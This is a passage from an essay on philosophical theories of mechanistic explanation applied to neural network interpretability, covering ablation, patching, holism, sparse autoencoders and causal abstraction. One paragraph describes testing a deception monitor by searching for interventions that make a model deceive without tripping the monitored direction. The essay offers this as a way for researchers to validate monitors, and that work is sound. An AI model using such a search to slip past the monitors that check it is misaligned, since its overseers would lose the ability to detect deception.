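Craver and colleagues call the whole set matched interlevel experiments. They added matching because unrelated facts about the same part can meet the other conditions. For example, touching the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and forcing ALML to fire extremely fast can kill the neuron. These facts don't show that a touch kills it, because a touch never makes it fire that fast. The kind of activity matters too. If a touch produces bursts of firing and an experimenter stimulates the neuron with a steady 80 pulses per second, both activate it, but the experiments may not be evidence about the same process. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general definition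 of "the same kind" or of enough overlap.

### The four conditions in a network

All four conditions have counterparts in interpretability research. Together they support less than a subsystem explanation often asserts.

| Condition | What the researcher does to a network | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Ablates the part on prompts that normally produce the behaviour | Contribution |
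| Stimulation | Steers, or patches in the part's output from another run, on prompts that do not normally produce the behaviour | Contribution, and sufficiency only while the rest of the network is working |
| Activation | Records the part's activity, perhaps with a probe, while the model produces the behaviour | None by itself |
| Matching | Keeps the part's activations in the range and pattern that ordinary prompts produce | None by itself, but without it the other results may concern different processes |

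Stimulation does not test sufficiency, though the two are easily confused. In the subject-verb model, patching head A's output can produce "are", but only because block C reads that output. A test of sufficiency would ablate the other parts, and none of the four conditions requires this.

Matching is a useful constraint on steering experiments. Suppose that a model's activation along some direction stays between −2 and 2 on 10,000 ordinary prompts, and that steering changes the behaviour only when it pushes the activation to 15. The result may help someone who wants to control the model, but, as with the overstimulated neuron, it gives little reason to think that the direction produces the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

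Ablation can also violate matching. If head A writes +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average output is close to 0, a value it never writes. Replacing its output with the average therefore shows both how the model does without the head and how it responds to an unfamiliar signal. Replacing +1 with −1 avoids this problem, but head A's output then indicates a singular subject while head B's indicates a plural one, a combination that ordinary sentences might never produce. Craver and colleagues' condition covers only the activity of the part under test, so a researcher who wants to keep the whole network in a normal state has to check more than the condition requires.

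Craver and colleagues note that structure can be evidence too, since two things on opposite sides of a membrane may be unable to affect each other. Transformers are easier to study than worms in this respect, because the researcher knows the complete wiring and can rule out some influences without any experiment. For instance, within the computation of a single token, a head in layer 20 cannot affect one in layer 10.

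### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Craver and colleagues give two examples of relevant parts that fail them.

An inhibition experiment can miss part of a mechanism when another part compensates for its loss. A person's two kidneys normally both regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do so alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the experiment detects no change unless the system is under strain. Both kidneys are nevertheless part of the mechanism. The same problem occurs in language models, where other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which is known as self-repair. Harder prompts may reveal an effect of the ablation that easy ones hide.

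The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, so it passes the inhibition test. It fails the stimulation test because nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it, and it fails the activation test because it does not change when the rider pedals. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component and say that every known mechanism depends on stable structures like this.

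Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket is not causally between pedalling and moving, because pedalling has no effect on it. If Craver and colleagues count it anyway, they need a reason to leave out gravity, mild temperatures and road friction, which the bicycle also needs. Craver's 2007 account could exclude gravity because gravity is not part of the bicycle. But the 2021 account describes phenomena as relations between inputs and outputs, and no longer requires a component to be part of a larger thing.

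A neural network has a clear boundary, so external conditions such as gravity are not candidates for parts of the mechanism. But many parts inside the network only provide background support. A constant offset, or a block that adds the same vector on every prompt, may be necessary for a behaviour without responding to the input. The step that converts the final vector into scores for the next token is necessary for all of the model's output. Researchers can choose whether to list such parts, but they should state their choice, because deleting an unlisted part could still destroy the behaviour.

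### Does anything besides causation remain?

Craver originally aimed to describe a kind of dependence other than causation. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the 2021 revision abandons this aim, since finding the parts between an input and an output is an ordinary problem of causal discovery. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revision reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. But Şerban does not think this undermines mechanistic research. Experiments on the action potential, a neuron's electrical signal, satisfy the four conditions and can be understood as evidence of mediation alone.

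This loss seems minor for interpretability. Researchers who study subject-verb agreement want to know which components carry the subject's number to the verb, so they need to establish mediation. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks a more practical question, which is whether the four conditions are meant to describe what scientists actually do or only to be jointly sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini give an example in which the conditions are not sufficient, which is a problem if they are meant only to be sufficient.

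### Three successful experiments and no influence

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe a system with two possible routes from input to output. Call the input x, the output y, the part under test h, and a part on the other route k. Each is either on (1) or off (0). The system can be in one of three background contexts, c = 1, 2 or 3. In this notation their equations are:

k = x

h = 1 exactly when c = 1, or when c = 3 and x = 1

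y = 1 exactly when (c = 1 and k = 1 and h = 1), or (c = 2 and h = 1), or (c = 3 and k = 1)

An experimenter runs the inhibition test in context 1. Turning on x turns on k. Since h is on anyway in this context, y comes on. Then the experimenter forces h off and y goes off, so the test succeeds.

The stimulation test takes place in context 2, where h is normally off. Forcing it on turns on y, and this test succeeds too.

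The activation test uses context 3. Turning on x turns on h, and y comes on, as the condition requires. Matching also holds, because h takes the same values throughout. By the four conditions, then, h is part of the mechanism.

But x never affects y through h. In contexts 1 and 2, x has no effect on h. In context 3, x affects h, but h has no effect on y.

As a concrete version of the example, suppose a language model adds a safety warning when a user mentions a medicine. The researcher wants to know whether head H carries the information about the medicine to the part of the model that produces the warning. Another head, K, always detects medicines. The three contexts are three kinds of prompt.

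| | Questions | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| When H is active | Always | Never | When the email mentions a medicine |
| When the model adds a warning | When K detects a medicine and H is active | When H is active | When K detects a medicine |
| Mention a medicine and ablate H | The warning disappears | No change, as there was no warning | No change, as the warning remains |
| Activate H without mentioning a medicine | No warning | A warning appears | No warning |
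| Mention a medicine and record H | H is active, as it would have been anyway | H stays inactive | H becomes active and the warning appears |

H does not pass information about the medicine to the rest of the model on any kind of prompt, but a researcher who ablates it on questions, activates it on stories and records it on emails could easily conclude that it does, because all three experiments will give positive results. H is active on all questions, whether or not they involve the medicine. In stories it is inactive, and causes a warning only if someone activates it. In emails it does respond to the medicine, but no component that affects the warning uses its output.

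This mistake is easy to make with a language model, because the experiments use different prompts. Researchers have to ablate on prompts where the behaviour occurs and steer on prompts where it doesn't, but they may record on whatever labelled collection they have.

Such mistakes would matter in practice. Someone who used H to monitor whether the model had noticed a medicine would see it active on every question and on no story. Someone who deleted H to stop the warnings would stop them on questions but not in emails.

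### How to avoid the mistake

In the table, no kind of prompt gives a positive result in all three experiments, so running all three on the same kind of prompt would expose the problem. Craver's earlier account suggests this remedy, because it restricted both halves of the test to the conditions "relevant to the request for explanation". The four conditions of 2021 have no such clause. Craver and colleagues could restore it and require a single context for all the experiments, which would block this counterexample with little change to their account.

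Baumgartner and Casini recommend an established test from the literature on causation. The experimenter changes the input while holding k at the value it would have had without the change. If the output y still changes, the input affects it through h. In their system, y does not change under this test in any context. When the experimenter holds h fixed instead, the input can still affect y through k, so k belongs to the mechanism and h does not.

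The test requires the experimenter to know all the other routes, which is rarely possible in biology. Activation patching avoids this requirement in a network. The researcher takes H's output from a prompt that mentions a medicine and patches it into a run of the same prompt without the medicine. Only components that depend on H can change, so any change in the warning must have come through H.

Patching also satisfies much of the matching condition, because the patched output comes from an ordinary prompt. In the warning model, if both prompts are of the same kind, patching would correctly show no effect on questions, stories or emails. But a researcher who patched H's output from an email into a story would get a warning and could draw the same false conclusion as before.

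H can matter even when patching it has no effect. On questions, ablating H removes the warning, which shows that the model needs H there. Patching misses this because H's output is the same whether or not the question mentions a medicine. Researchers who use both methods will sometimes get different answers about the same head, and both answers may be right.

### No verdict on irrelevance

Even with the context held fixed, the revised test can rule parts in but not out. A part that fails one of the four conditions might be irrelevant, or it might have a backup, as a kidney does, or be a stable structure like the bracket. Craver ruled out blood flow in 2007 because preventing the increase would not disturb the task, but under the 2021 conditions that result does not settle whether blood flow belongs to the mechanism.

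Baumgartner and Casini consider this a serious loss, because Craver wanted to judge explanations by whether they mention all and only the relevant parts. They point to a debate about whether devices outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Some participants hoped the revised test would settle it neutrally, but the test can only show that a device is part of someone's thinking, never that it isn't.

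Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 heads in a network and 12 of them meet all four conditions. This is good evidence that those 12 contribute, but it isn't evidence that the other 988 are irrelevant. The researcher could ablate all 988 together, but even if the behaviour survived, some of them might still be backups. If the behaviour disappeared, at least one of the 988 might be needed, but such a large ablation could also have disrupted the network in ways that have little to do with the behaviour.

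The revised test therefore does not support a safety argument that depends on the irrelevance claim. This is true even if more heads pass, as long as others remain undecided.

### The "no de-coupling" theory

Baumgartner and Casini have their own theory, which they say can rule parts out as well as in. It turns their objection to Craver into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without also changing its parts by another route, then perhaps that impossibility is the mark of constitutive relevance. Gebharter and Baumgartner had developed a similar idea, and the full theory appeared in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* in 2017. A part is relevant if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions:

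1. Parthood: what the members of the set do takes place within the phenomenon, in space and time.
2. Coupling: every cause that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set.
3. Minimality: no member is redundant, so the set would no longer be coupled to the phenomenon if one took any member out.
4. No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon a researcher brings in.

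Minimality excludes parts that merely correlate with the behavior being explained. A crash may stop a car and bend its ashtray, but it also damages the engine or some other working part. The set of parts is still coupled to the car's movement when the ashtray is left out of it, so the ashtray is redundant. The same reasoning excludes the air conditioning, which starts and stops with the engine.

For the two hard cases, the theory implies that both kidneys are relevant, because each belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not the same one. It also implies that the bottom bracket is not relevant, because the bracket and the bicycle's movement do not share causes in the required way.

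No finite series of experiments can prove that a coupling is unbreakable, so Baumgartner and Casini recommend trying to break it. If someone finds a cause that changes the phenomenon but leaves every member of the set unchanged, the set is ruled out. If long and varied attempts don't find one, the best explanation may be that the set makes up the phenomenon, since a purely causal model doesn't explain why the attempts keep failing. The conclusion that a part is irrelevant is also provisional, and it requires a long and unsuccessful search for any suitable set that includes the part.

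Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way, and objects that such accounts erase the difference between top-down and bottom-up experiments. Piccinini uses the objection to Craver's test against those who raise it, arguing that if the part lies inside the whole, an intervention cannot reach them by separate routes. Woodward makes a similar point, to which Baumgartner and Casini (2025) reply that part and whole are different variables and that their argument requires nothing more.

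The theory seems to face a further difficulty with networks. Suppose the phenomenon is which verb the model produces. Every change in the verb comes with a change in the final vector, from which the model computes its scores. The final vector is then coupled to the verb by itself, so minimality removes heads A and B from any set that includes it. A set without the final vector also fails, because a researcher could change the verb by altering that vector directly while leaving every head as it was. Hardly anyone would accept an explanation of agreement that mentioned only the last step. A researcher could instead describe the phenomenon as all the processing from prompt to verb, which is closer to what Baumgartner and Casini mean by a phenomenon, but would then have to say which details of that processing count.

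Coupling is still a useful standard for a monitor. A developer who watches one direction for signs of deception needs every change from honest to deceptive answers to produce a recognizable change along that direction. The final vector would be useless for this because it changes with everything the model writes. Baumgartner and Casini's method suggests testing the developer's monitor by searching for prompts and interventions that make the model deceive someone without a change along the direction. One success shows that the monitor can miss deception. If many searches fail, the developer can trust it more for the kinds of prompt that the searches covered.

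## The view that some behaviours belong only to the whole network

Simon, Craver and Craver's critics disagree about how to identify the parts behind a behaviour, but they all assume that there are parts to identify. Holists deny this for some behaviours, which they think depend on the state of the whole system in such a way that no list of parts and their functions would explain them. If a network has such a behaviour, a subsystem explanation of it will fail however carefully researchers run their experiments.

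### Two people moving their fingers

The philosophers Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein make this case about the brain in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008). They argue that mechanistic explanation depends on decomposition and localization, and that nonlinearity threatens both. In a linear system, the effects of separate causes add up. Simon's building is linear, so a stove in room 1 warms room 4 by the same amount whether the other rooms are hot or cold. In a nonlinear system, one part's effect can depend on what all the others are doing.

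One example given for this view is an experiment by Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. While their eyes were closed, their movements were out of phase. When they opened their eyes, the movements synchronized, and when they closed them again, the synchrony disappeared.

A simple model of coupled rhythms can produce this result. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be how far each person is through the current cycle, ω₁ and ω₂ the rates at which they would move alone, and K how strongly each adjusts to the other:

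dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the change in the gap between them, φ = θ₂ − θ₁:

dφ/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2K sin φ

Suppose the two people would move at 1 and 1.1 cycles per second on their own. With their eyes closed, K is 0 and the gap runs through a full cycle every ten seconds. If opening their eyes raises K to 1 per second, the gap settles at about 18 degrees and both people move at 1.05 cycles per second. If K is below about 0.31 per second, the gap never settles. Neither person moves at 1.05 cycles per second alone, and nobody could discover the threshold by watching one of them.

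Chemero and Silberstein point out that Oullier's team needed only one variable, whether the eyes were open, to model the result. The team did not have to trace how light reached the eyes or how nerves moved the muscles. Chemero and Silberstein argue that when parts are this closely correlated, scientists need a description of the whole.

In 2008, Silberstein and Chemero considered it an open question whether the brain is nonlinear enough to rule out mechanistic explanation. They took a firmer position in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2012), arguing that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. If they are right, mechanists must either broaden their idea of a mechanism or accept that some biological explanations are not mechanistic.

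Transformers are nonlinear too, but the finger experiment is a poor analogy for what happens inside them. Synchrony requires two things to influence each other repeatedly, and a transformer's components can do this only as the model generates many tokens that are fed back in as input.

### Parts that change their function

Holists also cite parts that do different work at different times. Burnston reports in *Getting over Atomism* that Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, reviewed brain-imaging studies in 2010 and found that the average area of the cortex is involved in at least nine types of task. Researchers call this neural reuse.

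Reuse alone doesn't threaten localization, because a part might do the same simple thing for every task, just as one adding circuit in a computer serves every program that adds. Localization is threatened when the part's operation itself changes. Burnston's example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as representing motion. However, 94 per cent of its cells also respond to depth, and MT can represent depth when nothing is moving. Testing MT only with moving patterns would therefore produce a description that is accurate for those patterns but incomplete in general.

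Burnston agrees with holists that cases like MT refute what he calls atomism, though he is not a holist himself. Atomists expect to describe each part's function with little reference to the surrounding system, and then to explain the system by combining those descriptions. Near-decomposability encourages the same expectation.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott on language models

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott apply similar ideas to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe today's models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components have countless weak, nonlinear connections. They think trying to understand a model by working up from neurons and circuits is as hopeless as trying to forecast the weather by tracking molecules.

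Proponents of this view also argue from size. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation will also leave out the rare, often dangerous cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer.

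The argument about size is strongest against explaining a whole model at once. A subsystem explanation covers one behaviour, and a mechanism can be easy to describe even if it draws on a lot of stored material. For example, one sentence can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory of any size. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and it applies to any claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

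Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its results. Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a model's activations as many features with only a few active at once. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

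The BERT and Chinchilla results could mean that the parts change their function with context, as MT does, or that each part has one function that the researchers described too narrowly. Only tests in more contexts would distinguish these explanations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the finding that models often keep much the same behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that the organization of the components matters more than any single component. But the result fits poorly with strict holism, since removing a layer should disturb a behaviour that depends on the whole network. Several layers may do overlapping work, and this redundancy would explain the result at least as well as their account.

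### Is a direction a whole or a part?

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers start from a high-level characteristic such as honesty and look for a corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers can then amplify or suppress the pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit this method with making models more honest and more resistant to attack.

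In practice the pattern is often a direction, which counts as a part here. An explanation that cites one direction in GPT-3's residual stream leaves out 12,287 others, as well as the components that write to it and read from it. Representation engineers start from the behaviour and circuit researchers often start from components, but both end up with a subsystem explanation.

In the residual stream, the number of neurons a direction involves depends on the choice of coordinates, so involving many neurons doesn't make a direction more holistic than a single neuron. For example, the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) is spread evenly over four coordinates, but a rotation R can take it to (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose we apply R to the stream, replace each W_V with W_V Rᵀ and each W_O with R W_O, and make matching changes everywhere else the model reads from or writes to the stream. Apart from some details of how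 models rescale the stream, the new network computes exactly what the old one did, and the direction now lies on a single coordinate. The same change doesn't work for the neurons inside an MLP block, because ReLU acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

A holist could reply that the direction summarizes the whole state, as an average temperature summarizes a building. An average is itself a direction, one that weights every coordinate equally, so being a direction does not show whether something is a separate part or a summary of the whole. A better test is whether the direction's effect depends on the other dimensions. If adding an honesty direction has the same effect whatever the rest of the stream contains, the direction works as a separate part, and its success is evidence against holism about honesty. If the effect varies with the rest of the stream, the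 objection to studying circuits alone applies equally to representation engineering.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to processors that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, used in early home computers, and a near-identical chip from the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an organism's behaviours.

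One experiment damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. The test was whether the system could then start each game and draw the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Each of the 186 transistors was necessary for exactly one of the games, so a neuroscientist might conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game.

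To see how such a result could arise, suppose that one game adds 40 and 30 as it starts up, while the other two only do sums with totals below 64. If a damaged transistor stops the adding circuit from carrying a one into the 64s column, the first game gets 6 instead of 70 and the other two are unaffected. The transistor helps to carry ones, so it would matter to any program that adds large enough numbers.

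Recordings from the chip were also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly involved in setting that brightness.

The chip in this study is about as decomposable as a complex system can be, though the study is sometimes taken for a holist argument. The chip has registers that store numbers and an arithmetic unit containing adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The damage experiment failed to reveal these parts, even though they were all there. The chip also shows that nonlinearity does not by itself prevent decomposition, since a transistor that switches on and off is highly nonlinear.

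### What follows for ablating heads

Jonas and Kording's result supports a warning about attention heads, although they do not discuss them. Ablating a head may disrupt one task and leave two others intact, but this does not show that the head is specialized for the first task. Suppose a head seems to matter for deception but not for arithmetic or translation. It might track what another person believes, which a model also needs to do to write a mystery story or correct a student's mistake. Deleting the head would then damage those abilities too, and calling it a deception head would mislead researchers about what it does.

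Ablation can still show that a part contributes to a behaviour. Each of the 186 transistors was necessary for its game to start, and ablation can establish the same about a head. The study also doesn't show that ablating heads is as uninformative as damaging transistors, because a transistor is a single switch, whereas a head in GPT-3 has about six million parameters and may do by itself what takes a whole module on the chip.

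Jonas and Kording say it would have helped to control exactly which code the processor was running when they damaged it, ideally a single repeated operation. Interpretability researchers can do this with a language model, because they choose every prompt and can build a set that calls for one operation. Jonas and Kording also thought that better theory would help, since people who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

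Even correctly identifying the part responsible for a behaviour may explain little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown imagines a researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those without a proper display all have damage to the video card. The card is responsible for the display, but the researcher still doesn't know how the card produces it.

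Researchers learn more from damage experiments when they vary the timing and the task. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, describes an experiment in which mice had to remember a stimulus, compare it with a later one, and lick left if the two matched and right if they did not. Disabling a motor area called ALM during the delay made the mice worse at the task. Disabling frontal areas made them worse only when it was done while the first stimulus was present. Disabling ALM did not affect simpler tasks in which each stimulus always called for the same response. The researchers could therefore infer that the frontal areas pass on the first stimulus and that ALM helps to make the comparison, an unexpected role for a motor area.

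### The mechanists' replies

Mechanists answer that holists have refuted only a crude version of mechanism, because an explanation by parts can include how the parts interact. The finger model, for example, contains two people, each with their own rate, and a term for how strongly they affect each other. Together, these explain synchrony, even though synchrony is a property of the pair. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* accepts that a mechanism's behaviour goes beyond the behaviours of its parts, and requires the explanation to also cite how the parts are organized.

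For parts whose function changes with context, Burnston proposes decomposing the system separately in each context. This works if researchers can say what a part does within a context, and if different parts change in different ways across contexts. In one of his examples, monkeys either reached for a target or used electrodes in their brains to move a computer cursor. The same motor cortex cells took part in both tasks, but the relationship between their firing and the background electrical rhythm differed between the tasks.

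Holists can ask whether the rest of the brain is what changes a part's function. Burnston replies with an imaginary version of Plinko, a television game in which a ball falls through a board of pegs. In his version, a lever and gears behind the board rearrange the pegs. Pulling the lever changes every path the ball can take, but the lever and gears explain that change, and collisions with individual pegs explain each path. In a transformer, the lever might correspond to an earlier component that changes what a later head attends to.

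Silberstein answers such replies in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, which argues that if mechanists no longer insist on decomposition and localization, they risk calling every causal explanation mechanistic, which would make their view trivial. Burnston agrees that this would be a mistake and keeps decomposition as a requirement. His version could still be wrong about some systems, such as one whose parts all did the same thing in a given context. But he accepts that researchers may have to add to the list of a part's functions whenever they explore a new context, so a complete account of what an attention head does on familiar prompts does not settle what it does on unfamiliar ones.

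Williams and colleagues reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who describe the mechanistic approach as reductionist. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing depends on channels that open and close in its membrane. No level is more mechanistic than another, so a researcher who studies patterns across thousands of neurons can also be looking for mechanisms. This answers the complaint about working from the bottom up, but not the one about rare cases.

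### Spread out or indivisible

Many arguments for holism start from evidence that a behaviour involves a large share of the system. This evidence shows that the behaviour is distributed, but a distributed behaviour may still be divisible into parts.

Suppose that 100 heads each add 1 to a model's score for "are", and that the model writes "are" if the total is above 60. Ablating any one head, or any 39, does not change the verb, so each head looks irrelevant when tested alone. The model has no good subsystem explanation, because no small circuit is sufficient and any 61 heads would be enough, which leaves no reason to cite one set of 61 over another. But a researcher who measures the score instead of the verb will see it fall by 1 with each ablation, and can explain the whole mechanism in a sentence. Holists can therefore be right that a behaviour does not belong to a few parts, even when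 studying the parts explains it.

The opposite case is a model that computes whether a string of random binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, and someone who knows all but one of the digits can only guess. Yet a simple mechanism can compute the answer by going through the string and flipping a stored bit at each 1. So a behaviour can depend on the whole input without depending on an indivisible mechanism.

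A behaviour would be indivisible only if each part's contribution depended on the state of most other parts. This would also have to hold for other ways of dividing the network and within a single context.

### Evidence for and against holism

Failing to find parts is weak evidence for holism, because Jonas and Kording's damage experiment failed to find parts that were certainly there. A better test would ask whether measurements of parts predict what happens when several change together. A researcher might divide a network into 50 parts, ablate each one and each of the 1,225 pairs on one kind of prompt, and use the results to predict the effect of ablating ten parts at once. In the voting model, this method would predict the score exactly. Holism would become more plausible if the predictions for the network failed badly, if measuring groups of three or four parts did not improve them, and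 if the same happened with heads, directions and other divisions. The researcher would also have to look for intermediate results, since a mechanism that flips a stored value could fail the same test. The case would be stronger if a variable describing the whole network predicted the behaviour where the parts did not, as the gap φ does for the two people.

Holism about a behaviour would lose support if a small set of parts reproduced it on varied prompts with everything else ablated, or if many small contributions added up to it. It would also lose support if the network behaved as before when a part was replaced with a handmade version built only from a description of its function. None of these results would settle whether holism is true of other behaviours. Chemero and Silberstein themselves expect some aspects of cognition to have mechanistic explanations, and see no reason to explain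 every aspect the same way.

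## The view that the right division depends on the purpose

Simon, Craver and the holists all decide how, or whether, to divide a system by looking at the system itself. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They object to the common description of interpretability as a search for a network's "ground truth" features or, in Sharkey and colleagues' words, as "carving neural networks at their joints". This description implies that a network has one natural division, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it.

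Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and which of these matters most depends on the problem. Williams and colleagues recommend the same approach to neural networks. Philosophers call it explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it along different lines, each suited to a different aim.

### Feature splitting

Their main example comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, d_n, each of length 1, and uses them to rebuild the activations x of a larger model:

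x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Here b is a constant offset, and each f is the nonnegative strength of one feature. Training penalizes the error in reconstructing x and the sum of the f's, so most f's are zero on any one input. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one feature often breaks up into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

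A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a model's activations are (10, 2) on contracts and (10, −2) on statutes. An autoencoder with only one feature will learn the direction (1, 0), which looks like a feature for legal text, and its reconstructions will be off by 2 each time. With more features, it could keep that direction and add others for the difference, but reconstructing a contract would then take strengths of 10 and 2, a total of 12. A direction that points straight at contracts needs a single strength of about 10.2. The penalty is lower when the total strength is lower, so the autoencoder splits "legal text" into "contracts" and "statutes".

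Researchers often treat splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that this follows only if there is a single true set. A single feature for legal text is better for filtering out all such text, while finding contracts requires narrower features.

That seems right for sorting documents. But suppose later components read the first coordinate to set a formal tone and the second to choose between "the parties" and "the Act". Legal style and type of document are then separate variables in the model. This can't be seen from either dictionary, but a researcher could discover it by patching the second coordinate alone. So whether splitting is misleading may depend on the purpose, and it takes an experiment to find out.

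### The realist view

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a trained network already contains a definite explanation of its behaviour, namely the steps by which it computes an output from what it has learned to represent. They call the ideal statement of those steps the network's ur-explanation, and they think the job of interpretability is to extract it.

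Faithfulness in the usual sense, called behavioural faithfulness, concerns only the network's outputs. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. An explanation that starts with b + c would match every output but get the intermediate step wrong.

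The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that ur-explanations exist by adapting an old argument about science, which holds that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them were far from true. Networks also predict well on data they were not trained on, so their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and experiments confirm that the activations represent what the researcher thinks they do, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong.

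The argument is a good reason to think that successful networks have picked up real structure. It gives weaker support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that each network's ur-explanation is unique. Physics and chemistry both make successful predictions about the same gas, and nobody infers that only one of them describes it correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that networks sometimes rely on memorized answers or faulty rules of thumb.

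In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Crude interventions require less detail than guarantees about performance. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The two sides still disagree about whether explanations at different levels of precision all approximate one explanation or are different explanations.

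### Causal abstraction

Either way, researchers need to be able to tell whether a simple account fits a complicated network. The best-known formal test is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Take the network that adds three numbers. The proposed account is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a particular group of neurons, G, holds S. The test goes as follows:

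1. Write the account as a small causal model, with a rule for each variable: S = a + b, output = S + c.
2. Match each intermediate variable to a part of the network. Here S is matched to G.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and save G's activations.
4. Run it on another input, the base, but patch in the saved activations of G.
5. Make the same swap in the account, taking S from the source and c from the base.
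6. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). Different ideas about G lead to different predictions:

| What G holds | Predicted output after the patch |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
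| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

If the network outputs 12, and keeps agreeing with the first row on other pairs, the account fits.

More than one account of the same network can pass the test. The statement that the network outputs a + b + c passes trivially, since it has no intermediate variables to test. A longer account, in which the network adds digit by digit and carries, might pass too. These accounts differ in detail but don't contradict each other. Williams and colleagues cite causal abstraction as a framework in which high-level and low-level descriptions can serve different goals.

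The test compares outputs, so it does not directly check that the intermediate values agree, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the network reported only whether the total was above 10, the first two rows of the table would both predict "yes" for the pair of inputs above, and the test could not distinguish them. The researcher also needs an account before the test can begin. And someone who may use any translation between variables and activations, however contrived, can fit any account to any network, as *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) notes.

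### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms that do cover the intermediate steps. They treat a network as a chain of components and an interpretation as a readable program with the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the program's values, and another translates those values back. Each axiom must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error a researcher will tolerate.

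| Axiom | What the researcher checks | In the adding network, on (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the program up to the same step. The translated activations should equal the program's values. | After step 1, the activations translate to S = 3 and c = 3. |
| Component equivalence | Give one step of the program the translated activations that the network itself had at that point. The results should match. | From the network's own 3 and 3, the program gets 6, and so does the network. |
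| Prefix replaceability | Let the program do all the early steps, translate its values into activations, and let the network finish. The output should not change. | The program supplies 3 and 3, and the network finishes with 6. |
| Component replaceability | Replace a single step of the network with the program's version. The output should not change. | The program takes over step 1 or step 2 alone, and the output is still 6. |

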